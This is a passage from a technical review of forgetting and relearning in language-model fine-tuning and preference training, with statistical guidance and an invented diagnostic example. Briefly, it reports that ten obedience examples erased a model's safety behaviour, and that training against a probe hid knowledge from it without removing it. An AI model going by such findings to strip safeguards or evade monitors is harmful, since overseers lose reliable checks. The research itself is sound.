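In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained it to answer questions about those people, such as where someone was born, until its accuracy was nearly 100 percent. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10 percent within 150 steps.

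To find out whether the facts were gone, they took checkpoints from throughout training, fine-tuned each for one epoch on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Learning one invented person's birthplace doesn't reveal another's, so a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. Instead, accuracy recovered to nearly 100 percent for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and to 96 percent for the last checkpoint, after 62,500 steps.

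Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting". They propose that the model kept its knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. They found that the first 150 steps changed the weights within nearly the same space as the original question-answering training had, which suggests that those steps were undoing that training. Later steps moved the weights in a different space, particularly in the bottom layers. Freezing the bottom layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 percent, and replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77 percent. Both results fit the explanation, although freezing still left most answers wrong.

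The recovery procedure also used half of the old task's data, so it shows that the facts survived, but not that a handful of examples would restore them. Until the model is retrained, it gets most of the old questions wrong, and the stored answers don't help its users. *CapTrack* accounts for this by measuring what a model can do with ideal prompting separately from what it does by default. It counts a harmful change in either as forgetting.

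### Fast suppression, slow loss

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied how long a suppressed ability survives. They used an artificial grammar, which let them track exactly what the model had stopped producing. In the main experiment, each sequence starts as one symbol, which a rule expands into two. Further rules expand each new symbol in the same way, giving 16 tokens after four levels. Every symbol has six alternative expansions, which work like synonyms. No two symbols share an expansion, so the tokens determine the whole tree of symbols above them.

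They trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions for each symbol. Fine-tuning added no new rules and did not explicitly penalize using the deleted ones.

Two probes tracked the deleted rules:

- **Generation.** The model wrote sequences, and the researchers counted how often it used a deleted rule. The share started at one half.
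- **Representation.** They took a sequence made with kept rules, swapped one expansion for a deleted synonym, and compared the model's hidden states for the two versions. A similarity near 1 means that the model still represents the synonyms in the same way.

A linear classifier trained to read a symbol from the hidden states provided a further check. It was fitted only on sequences with kept rules and tested on sequences with deleted rules, so it could not have learned the deleted rules from its own training.

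The model soon stopped generating deleted rules almost entirely, starting with those closest to the tokens. The similarity of the hidden states stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more steps before falling. During that interval, the model could still interpret deleted rules in a prompt and use them to predict what came next.

A prompt test during this interval would nevertheless have come out negative. When Luo and colleagues gave the model half a sequence containing deleted rules, it generally understood the text but completed it using almost only the kept rules. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer stores a behaviour.

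#### Why the learning rate matters

The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$t_{\text{suppression}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{representation loss}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Adam's updates have a size of roughly $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. In $t$ steps, a weight moves about $\eta t$ if its updates keep the same sign, but only about $\eta\sqrt t$ if their signs vary at random. The number of steps needed to move a given distance therefore grows with $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second. Cutting the learning rate to a third makes suppression, which comes from consistent updates, take three times as many steps, and the loss of representations, which comes from random ones, take nine times as many.

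This suggests that a consistent gradient suppresses the behaviour, while accumulated noise degrades the representations. To test this, the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped lowering a token's probability once that probability was very small. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low level, but the representations deteriorated just as before. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented that deterioration but did not stop the suppression. A KL penalty acts on outputs instead of weights, so it may not give the same protection.

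If the rule carries over to preference training, the low learning rates common there should preserve old representations for a long time. Liu and colleagues ran DPO at a learning rate 40 times lower than for supervised fine-tuning. At that rate, suppressing a behaviour would take 40 times as many steps, and losing its representations would take 1,600 times as many. But Luo and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, and DPO's gradients may behave differently.

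#### When relearning is fast

Luo and colleagues then retrained checkpoints on the full grammar and compared them with a randomly initialized network. When retrained from a point after suppression but before the representations changed, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than the randomly initialized network learned them. When retrained from the latest checkpoint, it kept this advantage only at the top level.

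The fine-tuned model never relearned the lowest-level rules faster than a new network learned them, because a new network needs very few steps, while the fine-tuned model first has to undo the suppression. Relearning also slowed down while the linear classifier could still decode the representations almost perfectly. Slow relearning can therefore reflect a strongly learned new behaviour instead of lost knowledge, although this experiment used only one random seed.

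#### English and French

The same pattern appeared in a 34-million-parameter model that Luo and colleagues trained on documents mixing English and French sentences. After they switched to English alone, French disappeared from the model's output well before step 100. They also compared the model's representations of each French sentence and a copy with its words shuffled. These representations became more alike after about 100 steps, a sign that the model was losing the ability to represent coherent French.

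When training on both languages resumed, the checkpoint from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards needed nearly as much training as a model that had only ever seen English. An experiment with English and Turkish gave similar results. In code models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a single formatting style, this difference in recovery speed appeared only in some cases.

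The interval between suppression and loss was far shorter here than in the grammar, so a team can't assume that a behaviour will stay recoverable for a whole round. Zheng and colleagues' model may have kept its facts so much longer partly because its learning rate was 12 times lower than in the bilingual experiment.

### Relearning savings and the control they need

Relearning savings are the reduction in training that a model needs to regain a behaviour, compared with learning it for the first time. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described the effect in human memory in 1885. If $n$ is the number of training steps needed to reach a fixed score, then

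$$\text{savings}=\frac{n_{\text{control}}-n_{\text{tested}}}{n_{\text{control}}}$$

The control is a comparable model that never had the behaviour, trained on the same examples with the same settings. A randomly initialized network is usually too weak a control. In the bilingual experiment, the English-only model learned French faster than a random network did, because the two languages share some structure. With the random network as the control, this faster learning would look like retained knowledge of French, even though the model had never been trained on it.

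In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter comparison on speech-recognition models. They trained a model on German, then on French until it recognised German no better than when its decoder received shuffled audio. The model later relearned German in 14.3 percent fewer steps than a model that had learned only French, and 12.8 percent fewer than one that had learned English before French. Most of the advantage therefore came from having learned German, not from early experience with another language.

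#### A worked example

Suppose a team has two policies that have almost stopped giving one-line answers on request. The team retrains both on the same 20 examples. As a control, it uses a model that went through the same training without ever seeing a one-line answer. The table gives the share of new requests that each model answers in one line.

| Retraining updates | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Control |
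|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| 4 | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| 8 | 92% | 86% | 75% |

Within eight updates, both policies recover to more than 85 percent and the control reaches 75 percent, so much of the behaviour can be learned from the examples themselves. Without the control, both policies would seem to have kept the behaviour.

The control needs eight updates to reach 75 percent, policy 1 needs four, and policy 2 needs about six. The formula gives savings of 50 percent for policy 1 and about 24 percent for policy 2. However, both policies started ahead of the control, which makes any fixed score easier for them to reach.

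Comparing gains in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, accounts for each model's starting level. Policy 1 starts at −2.20 and reaches 0, 1.10 and 2.44 at the three later checks, an average gain of 3.38 nats. The average gain is 2.77 for policy 2 and 2.78 for the control, which never had the behaviour. Policy 1 therefore learns faster than the control by 0.60 nats. Policy 2 learns no faster than the control, so its 24 percent came entirely from its higher starting level.

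#### Savings for a single fact

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, used this kind of comparison to test whether a model's savings come from a specific fact or just from familiarity with the words in it. One of the invented facts was that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. Copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, had one of three histories with each fact:

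- **Learned.** The training data stated the fact.
- **Control.** The data mentioned Myrorak and zoridium equally often, but never linked them.
- **Wrong.** The data gave Myrorak a different element.

Zhou then trained all copies on the same stream of new facts for 100 steps, retrained them on the original facts, and averaged the gain in log-odds over checks within the first 16 updates of retraining. Across 192 facts, the gain was 0.177 nats larger for learned facts than for controls, and the difference was clearly positive in all three training runs. Wrong facts had no advantage over controls, so practice at answering the same question does not seem to explain the result.

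The savings in training time were small. Learned facts reached 90 percent probability about 0.69 updates sooner than controls, which is about 18 percent of the time the model needed for a fact it had never seen. In one of the three runs, the uncertainty range for this figure included zero.

The model had also only partly forgotten the facts. Before retraining, learned facts still had a lead of about 0.4 nats over controls, although the savings remained positive after statistical adjustment for this lead. An attempt to force deeper forgetting nearly eliminated the lead, but only by damaging the model so badly that Zhou excluded the result. Between steps 50 and 250, the savings stayed at about 0.2 nats while the lead shrank and partly recovered. A model's current recall of a fact may therefore be a poor predictor of the savings from relearning it.

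### Whether probes can predict recovery

A probe can find a trace of a lost behaviour without retraining the model, but that trace does not always help the model relearn. Plantinga and colleagues tested this link. Their linear probes identified German speech sounds better in the early layers of the model that had once learned German than in those of the French-only model. Exchanging those early layers between the two models reduced the difference in relearning speed more than exchanging later layers did. The exchange result is stronger evidence than probe accuracy alone, which was also above the French-only level in the model that had learned English first.

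Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested whether a probe can forecast recovery. They examined 398 public models that other researchers had trained to forget facts about invented authors. Their readout estimates which words the later layers would produce from an intermediate state. They recorded $a$, the share of prompts on which an author's name was among the top ten candidates even though the model did not say it, and put the result on a scale:

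$$\frac{a_{\text{tested}}-a_{\text{never learned}}}{a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{never learned}}}$$

A score of 1 means the name is as accessible as it was before unlearning, and a score of 0 means it is no more accessible than in a model that never learned about the authors.

The median score was 0.69. Models with higher scores recovered faster in later retraining (a rank correlation of −0.70 with the number of steps needed). The scores were less closely related to how many more facts returned than the never-learned model gained from the same retraining (a correlation of 0.35). Among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, this second correlation fell to 0.18. The readout was close to chance at predicting which individual facts would return.

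Using the probe as a training target made it misleading. When Song and colleagues penalized a high probe score during unlearning, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28 to 39 percent. The penalty had hidden the trace from the probe without removing the knowledge. A team that uses a probe to monitor its policy should therefore not include it in the loss or use it to choose training settings.

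### Applying the tests to preferences and values

Preferences are harder to test than invented facts because examples of the same preference have more in common. A few answers that favour brevity can teach a model to be brief on all prompts, so testing on new prompts can't rule out that the model has just learned the preference from those answers.

In Zheng and colleagues' safety experiment, training on ten examples that encouraged total obedience lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score from 100 percent to zero, and training on ten examples of refusals restored it to about 99 percent. The original safety training may well have survived, but the researchers did not report giving the same ten refusals to a comparable model without safety training, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the recovery was new learning.

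Bhandari and colleagues' two training orders suggest a control for preferences. Halfway through the harmlessness-first run, the model has not yet trained on helpfulness. A team could take that checkpoint and the final model from the helpfulness-first run, and train both on the same few helpfulness pairs. If the final model's accuracy rose faster, after allowing for its higher starting accuracy, it probably still stored some of its earlier preference for helpfulness.

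For values, changing the prompt is the weakest of the three tests, because a capable model can argue for almost any position on request, whether or not it ever took that position by default. A more useful version varies the wording without naming the stance, to see whether the old answers return. A retraining test can use one set of questions for training and another for testing, as Liu and colleagues did with their 40 Republican answers. Models that had previously leaned Republican flipped more often than those that had been neutral. This may reflect savings (faster relearning of a lost behaviour), but the comparison does not account for how close each model was to flipping beforehand.

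A probe that can tell from the hidden states that a text supports immigration shows that the model represents the stance, not that the model favours it. Measuring how parts of the network affect the model's choice is more direct. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, did this with Llama-3-8B, using questions where a supplied passage contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining and the preferred answer followed the passage. They switched off each of the 32 attention layers in turn and measured how the model's preference changed. After DPO, 11 layers still pushed against the preferred answer on average, 8 of them clearly. DPO had changed the balance between the layers without removing all the opposition, but the experiment did not test whether the old preference would return quickly with retraining.

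Another unlearning method close to preference training is a variant of DPO that teaches models to say they don't know. Models trained with it had a median accessibility score of 0.59, so much of the suppressed knowledge was still readable. The results varied with the training settings, and one group of these models scored 0.15 and recovered only 2 percent of the facts. This evidence is still about factual knowledge rather than values.

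If a test shows that a lost ability, such as writing one-line answers, is still stored, repairing it may take little training. The same result points to a risk when the team deliberately trained the behaviour away, as with an unwanted stance, because a later round could bring it back with just as little training.

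## Running the diagnosis on a live training run

Blind comparisons, stance measurements and retraining tests take too much time and money to run them all at every checkpoint. A team can log the curves that are easy to compute throughout training and save the slower tests for when a curve shows a warning sign. The team should choose its tests and thresholds before training starts, because once results are in, it is easy to favour whichever measurement justifies continuing.

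### What to fix in advance

The team needs five things before the first round:

1. Human-labelled pairs that never enter training, with a record of who labelled each one, and a separate set of prompts for fresh comparisons.
2. A frozen anchor model, normally the one from before the first round, and a stored batch of its responses.
3. Tests of abilities that the model already has and its users need, such as answering in one line on request.
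4. Value questions, with a target for each topic.
5. A stopping rule, which states what triggers a pause, how many comparisons follow, and what happens if they settle nothing.

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of this kind for programs that improve themselves in rounds. A new version must gain a required amount on target tasks without losing more than an allowed amount on control tasks. Each round ends with a candidate accepted, a finding that none is good enough, or no decision, in which case the current version is kept. In six loops where a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote its own system prompt, the procedure decided every round correctly using an average of 19 percent of the possible scores.

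Those tasks had right-or-wrong scores, so the error guarantee doesn't carry over directly to human preferences. The three verdicts still apply, with fresh human comparisons as the target and the old abilities and value questions as controls.

### What each explanation predicts

The table applies when the reward is rising while agreement with the old human pairs is falling. Each entry compares the current checkpoint with one from before the warning.

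| Explanation | Fresh human judgements | Best-of-k quality | Unrecovered loss on old abilities | Stances | Brief retraining on the old behaviour | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive exploration | New responses win | Level or higher | Near zero | Within target | Little to restore | Value drift, if raters like the new stance |
| Hidden but stored behaviour | New responses lose on affected prompts | Lower if the behaviour has left the samples | Above zero | Little change | Faster return than in a control model | Lasting forgetting, except under retraining |
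| Lasting forgetting | New responses lose on affected prompts | Lower | Above zero | Little change | No faster than in a control model | Hidden behaviour, except under retraining |
| Value drift | Depends on the raters' own views | Often level | Near zero | Further from target | May or may not restore the old stance | Productive exploration |
| Reward overoptimization | No gain, or new responses lose | Level or lower under an independent judge | Varies | May move if the reward model favours a stance | Fast return if the exploit only suppressed the behaviour | Any row with a loss |

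These predictions are inferences from experiments that mostly tested one column at a time, many on tasks with checkable answers. Several rows can also apply to the same run.

### How much of a change is noise

If a policy wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 comparisons and a win rate near 50 percent, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and a 95 percent interval extends about 4.4 points either way. With 36 comparisons, the standard error is 8.3 points. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports that the ranking from a 36-sample evaluation changed when the evaluation grew to 500 samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 percent, a team needs about 780 comparisons, or about 2,200 for a true win rate of 53 percent.

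Comparing two checkpoints directly is more efficient than comparing each with a baseline. The difference between two independent win rates of 500 comparisons each has a standard error of 3.2 points.

To check whether the model has lost old abilities, the team can run both checkpoints on the same prompts and count only those where the result changed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. If the model's underlying ability is the same, each changed result is equally likely to go either way. Suppose that 30 of 500 answers go from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. Chance would produce a split at least this bad only 1.1 percent of the time. If the two accuracies were 70.0 and 66.8 percent, a test that treated them as independent would give about 14 percent and miss the decline.

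These formulas require independent observations. Answers to the same prompt are not independent, and neither are translations of the same question. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on a reading benchmark with many questions per passage. Sampling more answers per prompt helps, but with diminishing returns. If the prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, sampling four answers per prompt instead of one halves the variance, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

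#### Looking many times

A team that tests ten checkpoints at the 5 percent level has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Holm's correction keeps that chance to at most 5 percent. It compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to every comparison, including those a team might prefer not to report.

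Adding comparisons until a result becomes significant is a separate problem, because with unlimited data it can raise the false-positive rate to 100 percent (*Always Valid Inference*, 2015). A team can plan a fixed number of looks and use a stricter significance threshold at each, such as 0.029 for two looks. It can also use a confidence sequence, an interval that stays valid however often anyone checks it. Confidence sequences are somewhat less sensitive, though. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) found that ordinary methods could settle more at an early look planned in advance. Error rates also add up across rounds, so testing four rounds at 1.25 percent each keeps the total within 5 percent.

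Choosing the checkpoint with the best score can also create a false decline. That score, like the best-so-far score, is probably too high, so the next checkpoint will seem worse. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) shows that this bias guards against accepting a false improvement, but it causes false alarms for a team looking for forgetting. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a new score on unused prompts.

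### When annotators disagree

Changing the annotators can move a win rate about as much as sampling error does. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowdworkers with screened experts on the same pairs of responses. Even where each group was unanimous, the two chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of items. Switching groups shifted a model's win rate by 1.9 points (one standard deviation). A team that hires new annotators between rounds could mistake this shift for a change in the policy.

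More ratings per item won't always remove the disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) traced most of it to unclear requests and differing tastes in style, not random error. For an overall win rate, a fixed budget is usually better spent on more prompts than on more ratings per prompt. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) got more stable rankings from one rating on each of $n$ documents than from two ratings on each of $n/2$. Value-laden prompts are an exception because the team needs to know whether a change pleases one group of raters and bothers another.

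### Judges that mistake drift for improvement

Both people and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges chose the longer summary in about 74 percent of decided pairs, although the average gap was only 13 or 14 words. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people chose the longer answer in 72 percent of 999 decisive votes, and lists and bold text also predicted their choices. Longer answers may often be better, so bias may explain only part of this preference. But human judgement alone does not guard against a policy that has learned to write more.

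People and AI judges can still reach opposite conclusions. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) trained several small models with different rewards. Human annotators consistently gave low rankings to the model that AI judges scored highest, because they disliked its verbosity.

A judge's bias toward a familiar style is harder to control for. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. An iterative run can have this problem if it uses one model as both ranker and judge, since each round may then move the policy closer to the judge's style.

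Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, report a run where this matters. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct for three rounds with a form of on-policy DPO. GPT-4o wrote a sample answer for each prompt, rated the training responses and judged the final comparisons. The table gives length-corrected win rates in percent against two opponents.

| Checkpoint | Against GPT-4o | Against an older GPT-4 | Average length (characters) |
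|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.8 | 18.4 | 1,375 |
| Round 1 | 9.9 | 33.6 | 2,424 |
| Round 2 | 13.6 | 38.7 | 5,365 |
| Round 3 | 18.4 | 38.2 | 7,506 |

In the third round, the policy gained almost five points against one opponent and nothing against the other. It may have improved, or it may have become more like GPT-4o in ways that the judge scores differently depending on the opponent. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once and conclude that they cannot tell saturation from noise.

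Some checks take little effort. A team can have the judge compare each pair in both orders, since Jha's three judges reversed 24 to 45 percent of their verdicts when the order changed. It can also check whether the policy still wins when the two answers are about the same length, and have a third model rewrite both answers in one style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that such rewriting reduced a 7-billion-parameter judge's preference for its own answers from 8.4 to 5.9 percent. The judge's instructions and output format should stay fixed throughout the run, because one of Jha's judges gave the same verdict on only 47 percent of items after the output format changed.

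### Branching from the dip

Measurements at one checkpoint can't show what further training would do. To find out, the team can run four short continuations, each long enough for the policy to make visible progress on the new data. Three start from the checkpoint at the dip and one from an earlier checkpoint.

| Branch | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged settings | Whether the dip reverses, holds or deepens in that time | Whether it would reverse later |
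| Replay of earlier pairs | Whether old examples restore the ability while training continues | Whether the ability was still stored or the model learned it again |
| Stronger KL penalty | Whether limiting further movement prevents more loss | Whether that movement was harmful, since the penalty also slows useful learning |
| Earlier checkpoint, unchanged settings | Whether the same training causes the dip again | Which part of the training causes it |

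Each branch should keep the optimizer state saved with its checkpoint and run for the same number of updates. The KL reference must come from before the dip, or the penalty will hold the policy close to its state during the dip. Replay may also help just by adding training examples, so a control branch should replay the same number of pairs from the current round.

Published evidence covers only parts of this design. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* compared ordinary training, replay and a KL penalty, but it applied them from the start of training and used tasks with checkable answers. In preference training, Tsai and colleagues mixed in up to 30 percent of the previous round's pairs and 15 percent of those from the round before that. Without this replay, the win rate was 6 to 10 points lower, but they did not measure old abilities. The earlier-checkpoint branch could also be a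 remedy, since restarting was the most robust option in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

#### Why each branch needs several seeds

Two runs with identical settings can produce very different results. *CaveBench* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model twice with KTO, a preference loss that learns from responses labelled good or bad. Both runs used the same starting point and data but scored 35.0 and 41.5 percent on the same 200 questions. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the measured effect of one reinforcement-learning objective was positive with two seeds and negative with a third.

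If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average scores of two branches with three seeds each must differ by about 7 points to distinguish the difference from chance. The repeated unchanged branches provide a measure of this variation, but the scatter among the main run's last few checkpoints can give a first estimate with less compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that this scatter closely tracked the variation caused by random initialization and data order in pretraining. The match may be looser in preference training.

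### An invented run from warning to decision

In this invented example, a team is training an 8-billion-parameter assistant to give accurate answers in the requested format and to stay neutral on contested policies. Under its stopping rule, the team pauses training if any old ability clearly declines, then runs up to two batches of 500 blind human comparisons. If the results are inconclusive, the team returns to the last accepted checkpoint, from the end of round one.

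Halfway through round two, the reward is rising and an AI judge prefers the new policy to the round-one checkpoint in 63 percent of comparisons. Agreement with 1,000 human-labelled pairs has fallen from 61 to 55 percent, and the average answer has grown from 210 to 330 words. The policy now follows 31 percent of 400 requests for a one-line answer, down from 88 percent, and the team pauses the run.

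The model stopped following 236 requests for one-line answers and started following only 8, a difference far too large to be noise. On 500 factual questions, 24 answers got worse and 18 got better, a split that chance often produces. On one of 11 value topics, the share of neutral answers fell from 0.82 to 0.75, with a p-value of 0.03. Holm's correction requires the smallest of 11 p-values to be below 0.0045, so the team doesn't count this as drift but plans to retest the topic with new questions.

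Next, the team retrains a copy of the policy on 20 old examples. After four updates, the copy follows 85 percent of new one-line requests. A control model that never had the behaviour goes from 8 to 30 percent. The policy gains 2.5 in log-odds and the control gains 1.6, so the policy probably still stores much of the ability.

The branches each run with three seeds. The table gives the share of one-line requests followed at the end.

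| Branch | Start (%) | Seed 1 (%) | Seed 2 (%) | Seed 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 31 | 24 | 29 | 33 |
| Replay of round-one pairs | 31 | 71 | 76 | 80 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 31 | 30 | 38 | 43 |
| Round-one checkpoint, unchanged settings | 88 | 38 | 45 | 59 |

The dip doesn't reverse by itself in this time, but replay restores most of the behaviour. Results with the KL penalty overlap with those from the unchanged runs, so three seeds aren't enough to tell whether the penalty helps. Restarting from the round-one checkpoint leads to a large loss every time, which rules out a single unlucky batch as the cause. Restarting with the same settings would probably repeat the problem.

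The human comparisons are less clear. The new policy wins 270 of the first 500 and 264 of the second 500, or 53.4 percent overall. The p-value is 0.032, just above the 0.029 threshold for two looks at the data, so the result is inconclusive. The policy wins 81 of the 160 pairs with answers of similar length, which is compatible with no improvement but also with a win rate of 58 percent.

Following its rule, the team returns to the round-one checkpoint. It restarts round two with replayed one-line pairs and new training pairs whose two responses are similar in length. It still doesn't know whether the longer answers were slightly better or the raters just liked length. Reliably detecting a win rate of 53 percent would take about 1,200 more comparisons, and the cause would still be uncertain. The team decides that such a small gain isn't worth the effort.
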